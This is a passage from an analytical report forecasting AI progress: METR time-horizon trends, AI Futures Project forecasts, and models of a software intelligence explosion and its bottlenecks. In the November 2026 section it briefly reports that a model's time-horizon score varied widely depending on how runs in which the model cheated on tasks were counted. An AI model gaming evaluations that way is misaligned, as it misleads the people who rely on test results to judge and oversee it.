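| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
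| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at 80% its horizon is shorter than Gemini's.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, and AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely between them. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its horizon of about two and a quarter hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who gives AI the wrong kind of task could therefore retry it many times without success.

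METR also warns that its testers start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee might do the same work on a familiar project much faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore covers less work than that employee does in a normal day.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) released a larger test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, on which the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and Metavert gives the current estimate for models since 2023 as 129 days (confidence interval 104 to 158). Horizons grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year if they double every seven months, 8 if they double every four months, and 17 if they double every 89 days.

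### The November 2026 measurements

By spring, the tests had few hard tasks left. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR treated cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of these figures. At four months per doubling, the difference between the lowest and highest equals about a year and a half of progress.

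METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has more open-ended tasks than the old one, and some that should take people far longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that time horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months.

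A work-week is about 40 hours, close to what the earlier trend implied. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, a four-month doubling time gives 40 hours by Astra's release, while a doubling time of 89 days gives about 61 hours and one of seven months gives about 24. The work-week figure is second-hand and rounded, but it supports the four-month doubling time.

In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

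### Extending the trend to a work-year

The simplest forecast assumes a constant doubling time D, so growing from a horizon h to a target T takes D × log₂(T/h). Growing from 12 hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours is a 167-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings. The table counts from the release of Opus 4.6.

| Target | Doublings | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours), 50% success | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
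| Work-year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours), 50% success | 10.7 | September 2028 | August 2029 | May 2032 |
| Work-year, 80% success | 10.7 | September 2028 | September 2029 | May 2032 |

For work-year tasks at a 50% success rate, lengthening the doubling time from 89 days to seven months delays the projected date by two and a half years. Making the target tasks ten times longer delays it by 13 months at the middle rate. Raising the required success rate to 80% has almost the same effect, because Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. The starting value matters less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval, the middle date is about five months later, and if it was at the top, about nine months earlier.

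The doubling time matters most among these choices only because the table stops at 80% success and ten work-years. If the job needs 99% reliability, the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 implies a starting horizon of about 19 seconds. A work-year is then 18.5 doublings away, which takes until 2032 at four months per doubling. This estimate is only an illustration, since METR does not publish 99% horizons because a few broken tasks could distort them and measuring them would need many more short tasks. Still, uncertainty about whether an AI needs 50% or 99% reliability to usefully replace a worker is enough to shift a forecast by nearly four years.

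The target length is harder to settle than the doubling time because more measurements will not show which time horizon corresponds to AGI. A system that succeeds at half of the year-long, self-contained software projects it attempts might be close to automating AI research, but it might also be unable to run a school. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's original study revealed little about AGI and even counted against the most aggressive forecasts. The faster doubling since then has weakened the case against those forecasts, but not the claim that the study revealed little about AGI.

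### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a more elaborate model based on the same kind of trend. It centers on effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Chips, researchers and experiments increase effective compute, which makes AI more capable. More capable AI does more of the coding, which speeds up the research. The group gives a range for each uncertain input, runs the model many times with different values, and collects the resulting dates.

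The first important milestone is the automated coder, described in section 1. The model originally used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo, for example, chose the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need at 80% success, and the model calculated when AI would reach it. The model then simulates how quickly AI takes over the rest of research after this milestone, including choosing which experiments to run.

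During 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts to later dates. Their new model, released around the turn of the year, predicted the full automation of coding a few years later than the forecast behind *AI 2027*, mainly because they now expected less help from AI that could automate only part of the research. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was then late 2029.

By April 2026 the forecast date for an automated coder was mid-2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues had adopted METR's new test suite and added results for newer models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he reduced the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Only the last change was mainly a judgment about what an automated coder needs. If the horizon grows at a constant rate from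 Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months, and the lower horizon requirement brings it forward by another 6.

That constant trend reaches a one-year horizon at 80% in September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The model's dates are earlier largely because it allows horizon growth to accelerate.

#### The dispute over accelerating growth

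In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this assumption in the original *AI 2027* forecast. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, whatever the starting horizon.

With this curve, the starting point has little effect on the date. A system with a 12-hour horizon reaches a horizon of one work-year in about 22 months, and a system with a 12-minute horizon, sixty times shorter, takes about 30 months. With a constant doubling time, the weaker system would be two years behind instead of eight months. titotal argued that the early dates came largely from the assumed curve, and that the curve fitted past measurements badly.

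Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model, but kept the possibility of accelerating growth. He argued that an AI able to do every task a person can do, however long, has no finite time horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, horizons must at some point grow faster than any constant doubling time allows. He and his coauthors also thought that going from one-year to two-year tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

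This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards before AI gets that far, but it doesn't show when. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The faster doubling since 2024 could be the start of the bend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, instead attributes it to companies devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. That share can't keep rising for long, so the post forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027. The November figures do not show a slowdown yet.

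The authors have since relied less on time horizons. In the summer of 2026 they added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, by extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue and by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the true speed-up was only 1.04 times, which he considered roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months.

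Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

#### The forecasts of November 2026

The forecasts changed most for a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

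The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it estimated that Anthropic's test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

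Cotra's views have changed even more since her 2052 median. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that she now says some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Both remarks seem right. A three-year revision prompted by one report, with much of its evidence unavailable to outsiders, should make readers less confident in both the new date and the old one.

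#### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is also used to make forecasts, by comparing how far each measurable quantity has moved with how far it moved by the same date in the scenario, and averaging the results. By the summer of 2026, this put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

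The scenario's account of early 2026, which centred on AI doing much of the coding, was close to what happened. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario assumed. Its largest numerical error was on how much the public would care about AI.

This is a better record than most detailed scenarios achieve, although the authors graded their own work. The grading mostly covers the early part of the scenario, in which AI improves at coding and companies spend more. The later part, in which AI takes over research, depends on assumptions that no result up to that summer could confirm or refute.

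### Why the trend may not reach human-level work

Most of METR's tasks are tidy, with full instructions and automatic marking. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that they rarely penalise mistakes, seldom limit resources and never involve other agents. It also argues that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group of testers. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks, and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

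Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people would affect the time horizons more than their growth rate. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, all the horizons halve, the doubling time stays the same, and the projected date for AI to complete tasks that take a person a work-year is one doubling time later. The untidiness of real work is a more serious problem because it could matter more as tasks get longer, since few year-long projects come with complete instructions.

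The new METR tests support this worry. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies' own records provide another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit a curve like METR's, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2.4 hours, doubling every five months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a work-year towards the end of 2030 instead of mid-2028.

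The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only 13 minutes in March and 17 in October. Both figures are very rough because each is extrapolated from two points to well below the shortest tasks in the data. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, the figures fit Naam's calculation that 80% horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer than those inside OpenAI and Google. A constant gap of that size would delay the dates by about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

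METR has also tried measuring cost instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a human and an AI would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the human would achieve more for the same money. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At the assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. The best models made real contributions but fell behind people at larger budgets. METR has not yet reported the same test for Astra.

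Another problem is that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, because the best systems approach full marks. Scores then seem to level off even if AI is still improving. METR can add harder tasks, but longer ones cost more to time with humans, so it has to rely more on estimates. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, for this reason, the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical accident. The November results make that less likely.

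Better tests would still not provide a true scale of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, uses temperature as a comparison. One degree is the same step anywhere on the Celsius scale, but nobody knows whether moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as large an improvement as moving from one-month to two-month tasks. A straight line on METR's chart could therefore reflect either slowing or accelerating growth in the ability that matters. This weakens confident claims on both sides, including the claim that accelerating horizons are inevitable.

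Unreliability could also hold AI back in long projects. If a project has 20 steps and the AI has a 95% chance of completing each one, it finishes the project only 36% of the time. With a 99% chance per step, it finishes 82% of the time. Small gains in reliability can produce large gains in time horizon, which may explain part of the recent growth. This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the project. An AI that notices and fixes its mistakes can do much better, so getting better at checking its work might matter more than making fewer mistakes.

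Finally, the trend depends on a growing supply of chips, power and money. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run and doubles the amount each year would spend about $1 trillion on a run ten years later. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so shortages could slow growth before funding does. In the illustrative example for biological anchors, an end to budget growth cut the yearly growth of effective compute from a factor of 5 to 2.5. If time horizons keep pace with effective compute, a four-month doubling time would become seven months, and the projected date for AI to complete work-year tasks with 50% success would move from mid-2028 towards 2030. Better algorithms could make up the difference, but they would have to improve about twice as much each year as before.

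## Models of how fast AI improves once it automates research

The projections in section 5 mostly describe AI that people are improving. Once AI systems do that work themselves, the pace will depend on how well they do it. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument about this in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

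*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the feedback can run through a whole research organisation of AI systems, people, automated tests and data centres, as long as each cycle's improvements help produce the next. The argument therefore doesn't need a program that rewrites its own code.

Good was too sure that an explosion would follow, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may not if new ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something that AI can't supply. Even when machines design their own successors, progress slows if the difficulty of the next improvement rises faster than the machines' ability.

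### Sudden, gradual or continuous

In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that the change could be sudden. He thought general intelligence might depend on a few deep insights, since the differences between human and chimpanzee brains are fairly small. One project could find the missing insight first, and its system might then improve itself from below human level to far above it within weeks or even hours. On this view, people would have little warning, because AI could remain a minor part of the economy until shortly before one project overtook everyone else.

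Hanson, his opponent in the debate, expected progress to come from many small improvements spread across organisations that trade with and copy each other, so no single project would outgrow the rest of the world. His view is gradual only in this sense, because he also thinks the whole economy could one day double within months. Before that, people would see AI take over one kind of work after another, with many firms sharing the profits and none far ahead.

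In a 2018 essay, Christiano expected change to be continuous but very fast. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms research, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful, and people will use it. Progress would therefore speed up before full automation, which makes takeoff "slow" by his four-year definition from section 1. Heavy investment and large economic effects would come well before superintelligence.

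By the end of 2025, the leading AI companies were earning about $30 billion a year without having fully automated AI research. That fits Hanson's and Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's 2008 view. However, a few companies have the best systems, which fits Hanson's view less well, and world output is far from doubling in four years.

A sudden final stage is still possible, because the bottleneck described in section 4 also applies to research. Research can go at most twice as fast if AI does half the tasks, ten times as fast if it does 90% and a hundred times as fast if it does 99%, because people still have to do the rest. Steady progress in automation would therefore bring years of modest speed-ups, as Christiano expects, followed by a very steep rise when AI takes over the last few tasks.

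### The feedback equation

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the feedback with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The number of chips is fixed, so the only way to run more researchers is to make the software more efficient. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

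Progress can speed up even as improvements get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling. Suppose two AI researchers must write six papers to double their number, which takes them three months. If the next doubling needs 18 papers, the four researchers take four and a half months, so progress slows down. If it needs only nine papers, they take two and a quarter months, and if the pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last.

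The general version uses r, which section 1 defined as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Let S be the level of AI software, X the cumulative research so far and R the research effort at a given moment, which is the rate at which X grows. By the definition of r, S is proportional to Xʳ. Differentiating this relation and then writing X in terms of S gives:

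dS/dt = c × R × S^(1 − 1/r)

Here c is a constant. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so R is proportional to S. The equation becomes:

dS/dt = k × S^(2 − 1/r)

where k is another constant. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and has twice the research effort available. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table shows the total time if the first doubling takes four months.

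| r | Each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings (32 times better) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 11 months | 13 months | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 16 months | 25 months | 33 months |
| 1 | The same | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 40 months | 214 months (18 years) | 366 years |
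| 0.5 | Twice as long | 124 months (10 years) | 341 years | About 350,000 years |

When r = 1, research effort grows at the same rate as the difficulty of the next doubling, so software improves exponentially and each doubling takes the same time. Doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, but the table shows that the number matters much more when r is low. Needing 20 doublings instead of 10 adds eight months at r = 1.2 and more than three centuries at r = 0.7.

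Every figure in the table is proportional to the time the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and suggest that the doubling time might fall to a month or two after full automation. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about six months at r = 1.2 and about four and a half years at r = 0.7. Even at r = 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last, efficiency improves 32-fold in about the first ten months.

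The length of the first doubling depends on how much computing power each AI researcher needs. Eth and Davidson calculate that the chips used to train a leading AI system can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions. But the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of a human expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

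The equation can't hold forever if r is above 1. At r = 1.2, it implies infinitely many doublings within 37 months, which is impossible because a fixed set of chips can do only a finite amount of useful work. As software approaches that limit, r must fall, eventually to zero. If r fell from 1.2 to 0.7 after five doublings, ten doublings would take 50 months instead of 25.

Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to be just above human level. Humans are the first species on Earth able to do science, and probably not the most intelligent species possible. Training the first AI able to automate research will probably also take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. These are good reasons to think large gains remain, but they do not show that r would stay above 1 while AI makes those gains.

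### Estimates of r

Before AI does all the research, we can estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. For example, a typical class of algorithms for large problems became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Epoch AI did this calculation more carefully for several fields, measuring effort by the number of researchers, and Eth and Davidson collected the results.

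| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Typical algorithm for large problems (a rough calculation) | About 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the range for image recognition, the field that Eth and Davidson consider most relevant to leading AI systems, includes values on both sides of 1, which correspond to slowdown and runaway growth. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) report estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1, and they warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are poor.

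The choice of input measure alone can determine whether r is above or below 1. Suppose software efficiency doubled five times while researchers' cumulative work doubled four times. Then r is 5/4, or 1.25, which implies an explosion. But those researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year. If a measure that includes computing power doubled six times over the same period, r is 5/6, or about 0.83, which implies a slowdown.

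Eth and Davidson raise the historical estimates of r for two reasons. Better prompting, fine-tuning and supporting software multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double r. AI also gains new abilities that measures of efficiency miss, which might double r again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips grew in the past but is fixed in their scenario. Each adjustment is as large as the effect it is meant to correct, and all are informal judgments. The final range covers every row of the table of takeoff times, so the data support treating an explosion as a serious possibility but not as the expected result.

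For comparison, Davidson has estimated that r is about 7 for computer hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips, though he thinks these values may be too high. If AI also automates chip design, the resulting feedback loop could be more powerful than the one in software, but it would be slower to start because new chip designs need factories to make them.

### Whether computing power limits research

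The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research consists largely of experiments, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments and other training. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

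How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits research however much there is of the other. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. A standard formula, with equal weight on labour L and experiments E, is:

R = (½Lᵖ + ½Eᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/elasticity

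At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows how much research effort rises if labour grows while experiments stay constant.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the research | 2 times the research |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | About 250,000 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from the staff and computing power of four leading AI companies. Labour and computing power were good substitutes when they counted computing power in the ordinary way, but complements when they measured it relative to the size of the largest AI models of the time. If the two are complements, a shortage of either holds research back. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

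The two versions rest on different assumptions about which experiments matter. With more efficient software, an experiment of a given size takes less compute. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of the same size as before, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of experiments as well as the amount of thinking. Research effort still grows in proportion to S, and r = 1 remains the dividing line. But the largest AI models may keep growing, and researchers may learn little about them from small experiments. In that case, the number of useful experiments stays fixed.

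In that second case, r must be well above 1 for progress to accelerate. A company that spends its money sensibly gets the same benefit from its last dollar on each input, so labour's share of spending gives the percentage by which research rises when labour rises by 1%. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If that share stays the same, research effort grows only as S^(1/3), and r must exceed 3. Among the fields in the table above, only the logic solvers and the rough calculation for algorithms in general would meet this condition.

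Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could get around a shortage of computing power. They note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and study the data more thoroughly than people have time to. They could also work on prompting and other methods that need few chips.

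Other evidence points to a lower r. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many advances in algorithms bring larger benefits at larger scales. Researchers may therefore have found so many improvements because each new generation of chips let them try methods that were useless before. If so, they would run out of these easy discoveries with a fixed number of chips. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms help only up to a level set by the available computing power. The real limit is probably less strict, but even part of this effect would be enough to bring r below 1.

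### Other things that could slow it down

Training a leading AI system can take months, which limits how quickly each generation can build the next. Suppose no doubling can take less than two months. At r = 1.2, ten doublings then take 26 months instead of 25, but twenty take 46 instead of 33. The limit has little effect early on, but growth eventually stops accelerating and becomes steadily exponential, with a doubling every two months.

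Eth and Davidson reply that training can get shorter. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could make the training run a third as long and use the remaining factor of ten to build a better system. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Their argument requires every generation to give up some improvement to train faster, so it works best when r is well above 1.

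Some research also has to happen in sequence, because the result of one experiment determines the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, in which he argues that limits on working in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI automates research. For example, if research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a thousand times as many researchers would make research only about 32 times as fast.

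AI may also be finding the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that clears the lower branches quickly may be no use for the higher ones. An early burst of discoveries by AI is therefore weak evidence about how long they will continue.

AI might also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose that two programs each use half the computing power in a training run, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that program no longer needed any computing power, the run would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other program.

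They add that AI could become much better at research on algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Work on algorithms, like mathematics and much of programming, is easy to test automatically, while work in management and medicine is not. An explosion in this narrow ability could produce remarkable mathematics but have little effect on most jobs. Takeoff could then be fast when measured by the efficiency of AI software but slow when measured by economic growth, which is Christiano's measure.

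### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI already contributes enough to its own development that progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They multiply three numbers, and a product above 1 means progress would keep accelerating.

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. It plays the same role as r. They assume that the efficiency of algorithms and research effort both triple each year, so the value is 1.
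- The effect of better algorithms on ability is 6.5. This uses Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that algorithms twice as efficient do the same.
- The effect of ability on research is the increase in research productivity from one extra point on the index. They had almost no direct evidence for this number, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

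The product exceeds 1 if one extra point raises research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made programmers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That makes the product about 0.56, so the feedback adds to progress but cannot sustain an acceleration on its own.

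Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and other published inputs would change the answer. They cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency at the scale of leading systems grows by a factor of 2.5 to 10 each year. At a factor of 10, with research effort still tripling, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% they calculated. At a factor of 2.5, the threshold rises to about 18%. But they think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%, below even the lowest of these thresholds.

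The average over 16 points also does not show whether the gain per point has changed recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, more than the 15% required. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so their result describes 2025 and early 2026 better than it predicts 2027. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they found none of the possible bottlenecks decisive and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

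Their main calculation also leaves out reinvested revenue. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, likewise treats software as one of three feedback loops, alongside better chip technology and more chip production. The revenue and chip loops could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop alone could not, but over years rather than months.

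### How long takeoff takes in the models

Davidson published one of the first detailed simulations of takeoff in 2023. In his model, more computing power and better software let AI do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including tasks in AI research and chip design. This speeds up progress in software and hardware and attracts more investment. The result depends heavily on how much more training AI needs to do all tasks than to do the easiest fifth of them. If AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, going from the easiest fifth to all tasks takes four years before counting any speed-up from AI. Davidson's central estimate for this transition was about three years, and he thought superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year.

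Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulate progress from the point at which AI has fully automated AI research. They draw random values for the initial speed-up, r and the distance to the limits of software. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of progress at the recent pace would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

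The distance to the limits is the least certain of these inputs, because it comes from people's guesses about how far software could improve beyond the brain's efficiency. In a reply to readers, one author accepted that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range in both directions would also raise the chance that software reaches its limits early.

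The AI Futures Model, described in section 5, also covers the stages after the automated coder, first AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and then superintelligence. Once AI can do all the coding, the pace of progress depends largely on "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. Lifland, for example, assumes that the best researchers' choices are about four times as valuable as a typical researcher's.

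In the summer of 2026 the group began simulating the time needed to retrain AI systems, which made takeoff somewhat slower. The group then adjusted the results by judgment. Lifland made takeoff faster because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. Brendan Halstead set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and expert-level AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays. He also set a maximum of two, five or ten years in three quarters of them.

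| Model | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | From AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them | About 3 years |
| Davidson's 2023 model | From AI that can do all cognitive tasks to superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
| Davidson and Houlden | The fastest year after full automation of AI research | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress, 20% chance of over 10 |
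| *AI 2027* scenario | From a superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 1 year |
| AI Futures Model with Halstead's adjustments | From the automated coder to AI at the level of top experts | At most 5 years in at least half of simulations |

These results describe different periods, so some of the differences between them are not disagreements. For instance, three years of progress in one year might or might not be enough to reach superintelligence. The models are also not fully independent, because Davidson worked on two of them as well as on the report with Eth, and all of them depend on similar assumptions about how research effort improves software.

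Other forecasters consider a rapid takeoff less likely. The median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of HLMI, a later starting point than automated AI research. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These two forecasts also account for the possibility that AI won't have automated enough research by then, so they don't directly contradict the models.

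Most of the models also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Eth and Davidson think people might respond to a takeoff as they did to the COVID pandemic, tightening restrictions when AI advances too fast and relaxing them when the danger seems to have passed. Progress could then stay close to steady exponential growth even if r were well above 1.

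## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

The models in section 6 mostly start from AI that already does all the research. Measurements of how much AI helps researchers now are relevant to both the arrival date and takeoff speed, because they show how much of the work people still have to do and whether better AI has begun to speed up further improvements. This feedback could begin long before full automation. For example, AI might double every researcher's speed but still be unable to recognise a failed project.

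### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A hypothetical research team spends half its time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and agreeing on what to do next. It then adopts AI that writes code ten times as fast.

| Quantity | Value for the imaginary team |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |
| Speed-up on one task (coding) | 10 times |
| Speed-up of the whole team | 1.8 times |
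| Speed-up of overall AI progress | About 1.3 times |

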